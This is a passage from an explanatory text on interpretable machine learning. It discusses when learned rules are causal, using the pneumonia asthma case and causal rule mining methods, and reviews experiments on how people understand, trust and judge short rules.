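Even a rule without exceptions need not be causal. In *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025) describe a road that gets wet from rain or a sprinkler and is slippery when wet. If nothing else makes the road slippery, "slippery, therefore wet" is always right. But spreading oil on the road would make it slippery without making it wet. Eelink and colleagues use Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why, and argue that only knowing why lets us predict the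 effects of interventions. The sufficient reasons that solvers prove can therefore guarantee a prediction without identifying a cause of anything in the world.

### Causes of the output and causes of the outcome

A rule about a model can be a causal claim about the model's output or about the outcome the model predicts. Claims about the output are much easier to test, because anyone who can query the loan model can change an applicant's debt entry and see whether the decision changes. The necessity-and-sufficiency scores of Chen and colleagues also concern the output.

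Querying a model trained on a lender's records cannot show what makes people repay, no matter how many queries are made. In the records, 95 per cent of borrowers with low debt might repay their loans, compared with 80 per cent of those with high debt. Paying off a high-debt borrower's debts might then raise the chance of repayment to 95 per cent, or leave it at 80 if low debt only accompanies careful habits. The records would be the same in both cases, and so would the model.

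### The asthma rule

The best-known example of this problem comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A rule-learning method found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population.

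Invented figures for 1,000 patients illustrate what cannot be concluded from the pattern. All 100 patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 5 die. Of the 900 others, 100 go to intensive care, where 3 die. Of the remaining 800, 87 die.

| | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths elsewhere | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5 of 100 (5%) | no patients | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| No asthma | 3 of 100 (3%) | 87 of 800 (10.9%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |

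A model trained on these records will predict half the risk for asthma patients that it predicts for other patients. This prediction is correct as long as the hospital keeps treating asthma patients as it does now. But if the hospital uses the prediction to decide whom to admit, it will send asthma patients home and withhold the treatment that made their risk low.

The pattern reverses among patients in intensive care, where 5 per cent of asthma patients die, compared with 3 per cent of the others. But the hospital needs to know how many asthma patients would die at home, and this comparison doesn't show that. The bottom row can't be used to estimate the number, because asthma may be what makes pneumonia dangerous without treatment. If 4 per cent of asthma patients would die at home, intensive care does them no good, but if 40 per cent would, sending 100 of them home would cause about 35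 more deaths. The table is consistent with both possibilities, and collecting more records under the same admission policy would not show which is true.

The real hospitals only "usually" sent asthma patients to intensive care, so their data may include some who went elsewhere. But doctors probably made exceptions for the mildest cases, and those patients' low death rate would make staying out of intensive care look safer than it was.

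*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the error as a mismatch between the risk of death under the care patients actually received, which the model learned, and the risk if everyone received the same care, which the project was meant to predict. The table gives the risk if everyone goes to intensive care, but not if everyone stays at home. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know that patient's risk under both options.

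*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls the hospital's treatment policy a *confounder*, which normally means a common cause of the condition and the outcome. But here the asthma leads to the treatment, so intensive care is a *mediator*, a step on the path from the condition to the outcome. "Asthma lowers the risk of death" could be true as a causal claim, because a history of asthma gets a patient into intensive care, and the benefit of that care may outweigh the harm the asthma does. If the treatment is held fixed, the same asthma may raise the risk. A causal rule therefore has to specify what stays fixed when its condition changes.

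### Repairing the model

The 1990s project had models that were more accurate than its rules. On one dataset, its neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see the weight and change it. The neural networks had surely learned the same pattern, and there were ways to correct that. But the team worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home.

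Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. The model adds up one curve per feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features, so people can inspect each part separately. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above a random forest's 0.846. It learned the asthma pattern again and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

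Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for such edits and deletes the asthma effect. It calls this conservative, since one could argue that the risk should be higher for patients with asthma than for others. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects that such edits patch the model without addressing the real mistake. Users were asking what would happen if they sent a patient home, but the model was built to predict what happens under the usual practice.

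The objection is largely right. In the invented figures, deleting the effect raises the predicted risk for asthma patients from 5 to about 10 per cent. The higher prediction is safer, but nobody has measured it, and the true risk at home could be 40 per cent. The edit also corrects only the patterns that look wrong to a doctor. Every other weight, even a plausible one, still mixes the danger of the illness with the effect of the treatment it prompts. The editing tool's developers also smoothed out a sudden rise in predicted risk between the ages of 81 and 87, but noted that finding the true effect of age would take causal experiments. Still, a hospital that must use a model is better off with the edited one, because the original makes an error that doctors can already recognize.

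### A correct rule without its reason

The asthma rule came from data. Experts can also write correct rules that rest on a known cause but don't state it. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey analyzes a rule from MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections. The rule is not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight.

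The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones, which is a causal process, and permanently blackens the teeth, which matters because people care how their teeth look. MYCIN contained neither part of this reason. When a user asked why it had requested a piece of information, it could only show the rule that used that information. Clancey noticed this gap while building GUIDON, a program for teaching MYCIN's rules to medical students.

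A doctor who knows only the rule can apply it to ordinary cases, but cannot tell when to break it. If a child has a deadly infection and no other drug is available, survival matters more than blackened teeth. The rule doesn't mention other drugs that have the same effect on growing teeth, but the reason applies to them too. The reason also shows that the age limit is only a rough guide to a child's development, since nothing changes on the eighth birthday. Clancey's *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) gives the limit as seven, but the difference matters little to someone who knows the reason.

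Not every rule needs a causal explanation. Clancey sorts the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds:

- *Identification*: an organism with certain laboratory properties may belong to a certain genus.
- *World fact*: a male patient is not pregnant.
- *Domain fact*: a drug taken by mouth and poorly absorbed has not been adequately administered, by definition.
- *Cause*: steroids weaken the immune response, so a patient who takes them may get meningitis from bacteria that normally live in the body.

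For the first three kinds of rule, naming the property, fact or definition is enough. Clancey's causal kind is broader than the definition by intervention, because it includes rules that infer a disease from its symptoms. Such a rule has a causal explanation, but producing the symptom would not produce the disease.

A stated reason can be wrong. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. He later described such justifications as design rationales written after the fact. They help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct. Someone could easily invent a reason for the asthma rule, such as that inhalers protect against pneumonia, and this would make a misleading rule more convincing.

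### Causes as parts of larger conditions

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie gave an account of causes that closely resembles a minimal conjunction. Suppose a short circuit sets a house on fire. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, since the fire also required flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient. The short circuit was a necessary part of that set, because the other conditions alone would not have started a fire. But the set was not necessary, since an overturned stove could also have burned the house down. Mackie called such a cause an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

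Low debt has this role in the loan model. On its own, it does not guarantee approval, but "steady income and low debt" does, and neither condition can be dropped. An applicant with a guarantor can get a loan without low debt. The features in a minimal sufficient reason generally fit Mackie's description. The main exception is a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself, such as the lack of a steady income, which always leads to a refusal.

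Mackie's account also requires a cause to belong to every sufficient set of conditions present on the occasion. Suppose an applicant with a steady income, low debt and a guarantor is approved, and "steady income and low debt" and "steady income and guarantor" are both minimal sufficient reasons for the approval. On Mackie's account, only the steady income counts as a cause, because low debt and the guarantor were each enough, combined with that income, without the other. This verdict is awkward, since the approval did depend on having at least one of the two, but it shows that a condition can belong to a sufficient reason without having caused the result.

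The account is also useful because it draws attention to the other conditions in the set. Asthma went with survival only because the hospital sent asthma patients to intensive care and the treatment worked. The learned rule left out both conditions because they held throughout the records. An algorithm designed to find short rules will always drop a condition that never varies in the data, even if the rule depends on it and someone is about to change it.

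Regular sufficiency is still not enough to make something a cause. In a case Mackie later discussed, factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock and workers in London then go home. With suitable background conditions, the hooters count as an INUS condition, but the workers leave because it is five o'clock. Likewise, long employment in the lender's records guaranteed approval given the background rules, although the model ignored it. Mackie's account explains how causes combine, but we still need the idea of an intervention to tell causes from things that merely accompany them.

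### Searching for causal rules with matched pairs

A randomized experiment, which assigns the intervention by chance, is the most direct way to find out what the intervention does. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomly varying patients' care just to get better data is usually unethical. Researchers have therefore developed methods that look for causal rules in existing records.

*From Observational Studies to Causal Rule Mining* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2015) uses invented data on 430 employees to illustrate why counting is not enough to establish a causal rule. Of the men, 61 per cent have a low salary, compared with 52 per cent of the women, so "male, therefore low salary" looks like a pattern. But women are more likely than men to have a low salary both among employees with a college education (27 per cent compared with 20) and among the rest (71 per cent compared with 64). The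 overall figures reverse this because only 8 per cent of the men went to college, compared with 44 per cent of the women. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

Their method borrows the design of a medical cohort study, which compares people who were exposed to a suspected cause with similar people who were not:

1. Mine the data for conjunctions that go together with the outcome more often than chance would explain.
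2. For each conjunction, take the other recorded conditions that are associated with the outcome as *control variables*.
3. Pair each case that meets the conjunction with a case that does not but has the same values for all control variables, without looking at the outcomes.
4. Count the pairs in which only the case that meets the conjunction has the outcome (n₁₂) and the pairs in which only the other case has it (n₂₁).

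The rule counts as causal if the ratio n₁₂/n₂₁ is clearly above 1. One version of the test requires the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval,

exp( ln(n₁₂/n₂₁) − 1.96 √(1/n₁₂ + 1/n₂₁) ),

to exceed 1.

Suppose the invented hospital has ten times as many patients, with the same death rates, and its records show who received intensive care. The rule "Asthma, therefore survival" passes the first step, because the odds of survival are 19 to 1 with asthma and 9 to 1 without. The method then pairs the 1,000 asthma patients with the 1,000 others in intensive care. If no pair contains two deaths, only the asthma patient survives in 30 pairs, and only the other patient survives in 50. The ratio of 30 to 50 is 0.6, so the method correctly rejects the rule.

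The opposite rule, "asthma, therefore death", would have a ratio of 50/30, or about 1.67, and a lower limit of 1.06, so it would pass. But the method never tests it, because the first step keeps only conjunctions that are positively associated with the outcome in the whole dataset, and asthma is associated with fewer deaths. Li and colleagues justify this step on the grounds that association is normally necessary for causation. Simpson's paradox is an exception, and the method can miss a cause whose effect is hidden in this way.

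Matching also requires records of every common cause of the condition and the outcome. If doctors send patients without asthma to intensive care only when their pneumonia is severe, and nobody records severity, the pairs compare asthma patients with people who were already sicker. Even with complete records, the choice of controls can lead to errors. If the data contain almost no storms without thunder, the method drops "storm" as a control for "thunder" because it can't find enough matches. Thunder may then appear to cause damage done by the storm. Li and colleagues leave such cases for people to resolve afterwards. Some controls, like intensive care, are also mediators. If being a woman affects who goes to college, comparing men and women with the same education leaves out the part of the effect that comes through education.

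### How many rules survive

Li and colleagues compared their causal rules with ordinary association rules with up to four conditions, using census records and data on two sets of thyroid patients. They also counted *optimal rules*, association rules that do better than every shorter version of themselves.

| Data | Association rules | Optimal rules | Causal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census (Adult) | 3,108 | 976 | 46 |
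| Hypothyroid | 39,476 | 3,237 | 30 |
| Sick | 56,183 | 3,917 | 21 |

The number of causal rules is about 1.5 per cent of the number of associations on the census records, and less than 0.1 per cent on the thyroid data. These shares exaggerate how many associations the causal test rejects, because once a rule passes, the method discards all longer rules that contain it. If "college graduate, therefore high salary" is causal, the method never tests "male college graduate, therefore high salary". Optimal rules are a fairer comparison because they also leave out many redundant versions. On the census data, the number of causal rules is almost 5 per cent of the number of optimal rules.

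Li and colleagues justify discarding the longer rules by assuming that a real causal relationship still holds when any further condition is added. This strong assumption conflicts with Mackie's account, in which a cause works only together with other conditions. For example, a drug can help most patients but harm those with a certain allergy. The assumption also helps explain why 99 per cent of the causal rules have only one or two conditions.

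The method did well on simulated data with known causes. In 10 of 15 datasets, every single-condition rule it reported was a true cause, and it found between 52 and 100 per cent of the causes in each. In another four datasets, it found all 12 known causes that consisted of two conditions, but it also reported 39 other pairs that Li and colleagues could not check. The true causes are not known for real data such as the census records, in which this method found 46 relationships and three other causal methods found 53, 46 and 19. The rules differed considerably between methods, so at least some of the methods must be reporting false causes or missing true ones.

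### Cautious estimates of a rule's effect

Budhathoki and colleagues start from the effect e(C) and ask when existing records are enough to calculate it. They divide the recorded variables into those that can appear in a rule and a set Z of controls, and prove that four conditions are sufficient:

- The outcome does not influence any variable that can appear in a rule.
- Those variables do not influence the controls.
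- They do not influence one another.
- No unrecorded variable influences them.

The effect is then the difference in outcomes within each group z of cases with the same control values, averaged over the groups:

e(C) = Σ_z P(z) [P(y | C, z) − P(y | not C, z)].

This measure can answer the question that the asthma rule could not, if the data allow it. Suppose the condition is intensive care, the outcome is survival, and the control is asthma. Among patients without asthma, 97 per cent survive in intensive care and 89.1 per cent elsewhere, a difference of about 8 percentage points. This difference is the causal effect only if nothing unrecorded, such as severity, influenced who went to intensive care. For asthma patients, the probability of survival elsewhere is undefined, so the average is undefined too.

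Small groups cause a related problem, because a search for the largest effect, like a search for the highest precision, favors lucky results. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each difference. With their usual setting, the penalty is the sum of two terms of the form 1/√(n + 2), where n is the number of cases in the group that meet the rule in one term and the number that don't in the other. They also add two imaginary cases, one with the outcome and one without it, to the cases that meet the rule, and another two to those that don't.

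Suppose 504 of 1,000 patients recover and there are no controls. The method compares two rules as follows.

| | Recovered, rule met | Recovered, rule not met | Plain difference | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 4 of 4 | 500 of 996 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Rule B | 280 of 400 | 224 of 600 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Rule A, which is based on four patients, scores higher on the plain difference, while rule B scores higher on the cautious estimate. As the number of cases grows, the penalty in the cautious estimate shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the true effect. In simulations where only one of six candidate variables mattered, using the cautious estimate led to the correct rule more often than using the alternatives, especially in small samples.

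The imaginary cases also let the method produce an estimate where it has no data. They give asthma patients outside intensive care a survival rate of one half. The penalty is so large that the estimated benefit of intensive care for asthma patients is −0.36. A search for large effects will sensibly skip such a rule, but the negative estimate is not evidence that intensive care harms anyone.

The penalty for small samples doesn't correct for hidden causes, as the team's main example shows. Budhathoki and colleagues looked for causes of survival among 891 passengers of the Titanic. The best rule was "female and travelling in first or second class", which covered 19 per cent of passengers and had an estimated effect of 0.576. The next two rules only added a limit on the number of relatives aboard, which excluded two or three of the 170 passengers the best rule covered. The team judged that no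 recorded variable was a common cause, so they used no controls. Without controls, the formula reduces to the difference in survival rates between passengers who met the rule and those who didn't. Apart from the penalty, this is the same calculation as for a pattern, so the causal interpretation depends entirely on the assumption that there were no common causes. Historical accounts of the evacuation make that assumption believable here, but it wasn't tested with the data.

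This method adds the requirement that the variables in a rule do not influence one another, which Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge can be a strong assumption. They dropped fares because of it, since they took fares to determine a passenger's class. The requirement also rules out many ordinary explanations. *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Hans, who is 93 and moves poorly. Its method starts from a diagram of causes and works backwards from his mobility. It explains that his mobility is bad because of his bad health, which is mostly due to his age, although he eats well. A conjunction such as "old and in bad health" would list both conditions without showing that one contributed to the other. Zečević and colleagues also show that existing explanation methods can give non-causal answers even when the model they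 explain is causal.

### The case for patterns

For many purposes, a pattern is enough. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers as it stands but needs correcting before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer who wants to know how many asthma patients will die under present care should expect 5 in 100. Correcting the model for the effect of treatment would make this forecast worse. But the forecast depends on hospitals keeping their policy, so the insurer has to watch for changes.

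Patterns are also better for auditing a model. The 1990s team discovered the asthma problem because a rule explicitly linked asthma to lower risk. A causal filter that matched patients by treatment would have removed that rule, but the models would still have used asthma to lower the predicted risk. Anyone auditing a model especially needs to see its non-causal patterns, because those are the ones that fail when policies change.

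*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) turns this kind of audit into a procedure. Clinicians estimated the risk of death for groups of intensive-care patients defined by learned rules, and the researchers compared their ranking with the actual death rates. Large disagreements showed which rules were worth investigating. In some cases the clinicians seemed to be wrong. For example, they seemed to overestimate the danger of being over 80 for patients whose condition was otherwise fairly good. The researchers also found that replacing missing blood oxygen measurements with the average value can make a model predict the wrong risk for patients whose oxygen really is near the average. Someone searching for causes of death would have no reason to report this, because it is a fault in the data rather than a fact about patients.

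Such audits find only what the rules include. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the science association AAAS, the 1990s rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The neural networks had probably learned to predict lower risk for patients with either condition, but nobody noticed until the later model displayed every feature.

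Another advantage of patterns is that people can test them without assuming anything about hidden common causes. To check a rule's precision, we collect new cases that meet its conditions and count the exceptions. We cannot use new cases to refute the claim that no unrecorded variable influenced both the condition and the outcome, because that variable is not recorded in them either. Budhathoki and colleagues state that it is impossible to draw causal conclusions from such records without assumptions.

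Causal rules may also leave many cases without an explanation. Li and colleagues warn that their rules may be too few for classification, because some records match none of them. A lender who has to give every applicant a reason could not rely on these rules alone, though they could still help an applicant who wants to know what to change.

Using a pattern to choose a policy is risky. Angelino and colleagues warn against using the rule lists that CORELS produces in this way, partly because the lists make no causal claim. The lists also leave out the costs of true and false positives (here, correct and mistaken predictions of a new charge) and the cost of gathering information. One of their rules predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, but it doesn't show whether detention, supervision or treatment would prevent the new offence. Even if it did, a court would have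 to weigh the harm of detaining people who would not have reoffended against the benefit of detaining those who would.

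## What people understand from short rules

Anyone who can query a model can count the exceptions to a rule, but only experiments with people show what readers understand from it. These experiments measure different things. Suppose a bank employee reads the rule "steady income and low debt, therefore approved". An experimenter can ask her to predict the loan model's decision about the next applicant, test whether she notices the model's mistakes, ask how convincing she finds the rule, or record how often she follows the model's advice.

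In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if a user is more likely to accept it. A model can be comprehensible without being plausible. In their example, everybody can apply a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, but nobody would believe it.

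### Predicting the model's answer

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared small decision trees with lists of weights as explanations of neural networks. One network sorted wines by quality and another sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous, each from six features. The 340 participants predicted a network's answers in 40 trials. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

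People who could see the tree on screen answered correctly for 78.7 per cent of the mushrooms and 74.8 per cent of the wines. When they had to remember the tree, they scored 63.9 per cent on each. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The trees matched the networks in nine cases out of ten, so following them perfectly would have given about 90 per cent. The weights were easier to remember, since hiding them made no significant difference. People who had to rely on memory did better on wines with weights (72.3 per cent) than with trees. People who could see the explanation did much worse on mushrooms with weights (65.6 per cent) than with trees. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the mushroom features combine in less additive ways. They excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the general public would probably score lower.

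*Comprehension* can also be defined so that an explanation counts only if people remember it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) has one group study examples and another study a machine's explanation, then tests both on new cases without letting them look back at what they studied. By this standard, according to the paper's title, explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning.

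In another task, Rawshan and colleagues asked people to change one feature so that the network's answer would change. For wines, people succeeded in 43.6 per cent of trials when shown weights and 26.8 per cent when shown trees. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference. People who had seen trees made smaller changes, probably because they remembered the printed thresholds and aimed just past them. Aiming just past a threshold fails when the model's boundary is further away. If a tree that imitates a loan model has the condition "debt below $10,000" but the model's real limit is $8,000, an applicant who reduces a debt to $9,900 satisfies the rule but is still refused.

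Earlier comparisons also disagree about whether rules or weights help people more. According to Rawshan and colleagues, anchors helped people predict more precisely and with less effort in some of the tasks Ribeiro and colleagues set in 2018, but a broader comparison found that LIME's weights helped people more than rules did. Neither form is best for every task and dataset.

How the rules are arranged matters too. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2016 experiment in which people described unordered rule sets faster and more accurately than rule lists. The participants were 47 students in a data mining course. Each saw either a set or a list of rules for diagnosing diseases, wrote two descriptions of the patients with a given disease, and answered ten true-or-false questions.

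| Measure | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false answer | 28 | 36 |

Students who read a list often forgot that a rule applies only to patients who match none of the rules above it. Some made the opposite mistake and wrote, for example, that patients without lung cancer are likely to have depression. These mistakes are good evidence that readers misunderstand "else if", but the size of the gap between sets and lists is less certain, because the two were different models and the team that ran the test had developed the method that produced the sets. Rules in the set had about three conditions on average, compared with more than eight in the list when the conditions in the rules above are included.

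People can also predict a model's answers without knowing its rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI followed a known rule about local peaks and troughs. Of 51 people who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the AI's answers. Of those 23, 12 stated the rule correctly, nine stated a wrong one and two reported no pattern. In a group whose explanations were 85 per cent correct, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but nine of those 17 predicted less than 80 per cent of the answers. The paper treats the stated rules as secondary evidence because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

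### Noticing errors and trusting the model

An employee who predicts the loan model perfectly will also predict its mistakes. To recognize them as mistakes, she needs information the model wasn't given, for example that an applicant's recorded income is out of date. A rule can help by showing which entries to check, but it can also make a wrong decision look well founded.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that rule-based and example-based explanations were persuasive in user studies and often made people rely more on the AI's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong.

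People who rely more on a model can make more correct decisions overall while catching fewer of its errors. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loans, and an employee accepts 70 per cent of its correct decisions and 70 per cent of its wrong ones. She accepts 56 correct decisions and overturns six wrong ones, so 62 loans are decided correctly. If she accepts 90 per cent of each after seeing rules, the total rises to 74, but she overturns only two of the 20 wrong decisions. An experiment that measured only final accuracy would show the improvement but not the drop in errors caught.

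Longer explanations may lead people to trust a model too much. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of systems that advise doctors, in which overly detailed explanations raised trust but led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but lowered trust. High trust on a questionnaire is therefore a good result only if that trust is warranted.

### Length and working memory

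The usual argument for short rules is that people can keep only a small amount of information in working memory. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items. Koriche and Bounia cite a limit of four or five variables and add that k features with c possible values each have cᵏ combinations. Five yes/no features have 32 combinations, and five features with ten values each have 100,000. This growth is a problem for readers who want to know what a model does in every combination, but not for readers of a single rule, who have only one combination to check.

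An item in Miller's sense can also be a group of smaller ones. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember one by one but easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A rule with six conditions might therefore be manageable if some of them form a familiar unit, such as "good credit history".

Lage and colleagues tested these ideas with handwritten sets of rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive. Participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked a given one, or said whether changing one fact would make a difference. The sets had between two and ten rules, with two or five terms in each "then" part. Other versions repeated conditions or introduced new concepts, which are combinations of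 conditions that recur in several rules. The table below gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Extra seconds, medical rules | Extra seconds, food rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in the "then" part | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |
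| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had statistically significant effects for both kinds of rule, length for only one, and repetition for neither. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed people down instead of causing mistakes. Participants also rated longer rule sets as harder to use. Questions about a changed fact were harder than working out a recommendation, and people answered them less accurately.

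The result for separate definitions is surprising, because Miller's argument suggests that naming a group of conditions should help. The reason may be that CIA is already familiar, whereas the participants had just met the new concepts and had to look them up. If so, a short rule in unfamiliar terms can take longer to read than a long rule in familiar ones. That would be another reason to settle the meaning of the symbols beforehand.

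These experiments only weakly support a limit of five or seven conditions. Lage and colleagues kept the rules on screen, so participants needed to search and read more than remember. They also didn't vary the number of conditions in the "if" part on its own, because their pilot work suggested that people could scan it quickly. Rawshan and colleagues did test memory, but their trees had only two or three levels, and the difference in size had no significant effect. Neither experiment compared how well people remember, say, a rule of three conditions and a rule of eight.

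### When longer rules are more convincing

A rule that is easy to apply may still be unconvincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they found them too short. In a 2011 study, 100 students found larger models more comprehensible when the subject was familiar (labor agreements), but smaller ones more comprehensible when it was unfamiliar (contact lenses). Other researchers found that people took longer and made more mistakes with larger models.

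Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore tested plausibility separately. They showed people pairs of learned rules, one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases and mostly had similar precision. Participants rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale, without knowing the coverage or precision. Kendall's τ, a measure of correlation, is positive if people preferred longer rules, negative if they preferred shorter ones, and zero if length made no difference.

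| What the rules predicted | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of living in a city | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Rate of traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Whether a movie has good ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

Only the first two correlations differ significantly from zero. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that people always find shorter rules more plausible, but weaker evidence that they prefer longer ones. The largest effect comes from only ten pairs of mushroom rules, so it may depend on the particular conditions in those rules. For example, one short rule classified a mushroom as edible by smell alone, while the longer rule paired with it used the gills, stalk, ring and spores.

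Longer rules can also be more informative. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" identifies elephants, but a reader who has never seen one learns nothing about their size, skin or ears. Two algorithms each found a rule for poisonous mushrooms that has no exceptions in the data. One rule has a single condition, a foul smell, and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. The other describes the veil, gills, bruising, ring and stalk, and covers 2,192. The short rule is better for classifying a mushroom quickly, and the long one is better for learning what many poisonous mushrooms look like.

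This defense of long rules works only if readers take the extra conditions as description. Long employment may belong in a description of a typical approved applicant, but not in an explanation of the loan model's decision. A designer who chooses rules by how plausible people find them may add such conditions because they make the rule more convincing.

### The conjunction fallacy

Psychologists have studied a related mistake since the 1980s. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old who is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that 85 per cent chose the second answer. It cannot be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank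 teller:

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller).

This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to *representativeness*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a typical picture. Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the fit even though it lowers the probability.

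The inequality applies to a rule's coverage, which is how often all its conditions hold together. Adding a condition cannot raise coverage, but it can raise precision, so someone who trusts "steady income and low debt, therefore approved" more than "steady income, therefore approved" is reasoning correctly. The mistake is to trust a rule more because of a condition that makes the applicant look more like a typical good borrower but does not raise precision, as with "long employment".

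Readers may also misunderstand "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not only people who belong to both. Someone who read "steady income and low debt" this way would apply the rule to everyone with either advantage. The rule would then seem to cover 12 of the 16 inputs in the loan model instead of four, and the model approves only six of those 12.

Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated their experiment with a harder entrance test. It included rules with mutually exclusive conditions, which only people who understood "and" could judge correctly. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (0.28), so misreading "and" may explain part of it. But the new test also excluded many more people. For mushrooms, 44 per cent failed it, compared with 13 per cent before. The remaining participants may have differed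 in other ways, such as being more careful in general.

Showing readers both precision and coverage does not solve the problem, because they tend to overlook coverage. In one pair of movie rules, "English-language, therefore bad" was correct for 518 of 995 films (52 per cent). Adding "released in 2010" narrowed the rule to 55 films, and it was correct for 29 of them (53 per cent). With only 55 films, chance could easily shift precision by seven points, so the longer rule's one-point advantage is not meaningful. When Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people these figures, people tended to prefer rules with higher precision (τ = 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect. Since longer rules often have higher precision and lower coverage, showing both numbers may lead readers to choose rules based on very few cases.

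### Rules whose terms belong together

A rule may also be easier to understand if it has *semantic coherence*, meaning that its conditions concern related things, such as income and debt. *Extraction of Semantically Coherent Rules from Interpretable Models* (Mahya and Fürnkranz, 2025) presents CORIFEE-Coh, a method that builds a new, more coherent set of rules from those of several existing models.

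The method arranges the features in a tree of concepts, using general databases of word meanings. It measures the similarity of two features a and b by

2 · depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b)),

where c is the most specific concept that includes both, and depth is the distance from the top of the tree. Suppose that income, debt and employment are all at depth 4. If income and debt share the concept "personal finances" at depth 3, their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. If employment shares only a very general concept at depth 1 with each of them, those similarities are 0.25. The rule "steady income and low debt" then has a coherence of 0.75. Adding long employment lowers the average over the three pairs to 0.42.

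CORIFEE-Coh groups similar features, starts with rules of one condition, and merges pairs of rules if the result scores high enough on

(1 − α) · (predictive quality) + α · (coherence).

Predictive quality is a rule's precision, estimated more cautiously when the rule covers few cases. The best balance in the tests came at α = 0.8, where coherence has four times the weight of predictive quality. On census records, the new set of 30 rules was 80.3 per cent accurate, compared with 82.7 per cent for the random forest that supplied the original rules, which had 34,553. Average similarity rose from 0.137 to 0.383. Similarity also rose on the other two datasets, while accuracy fell by 3.3 points for heart disease and 4.0 points for Titanic passengers.

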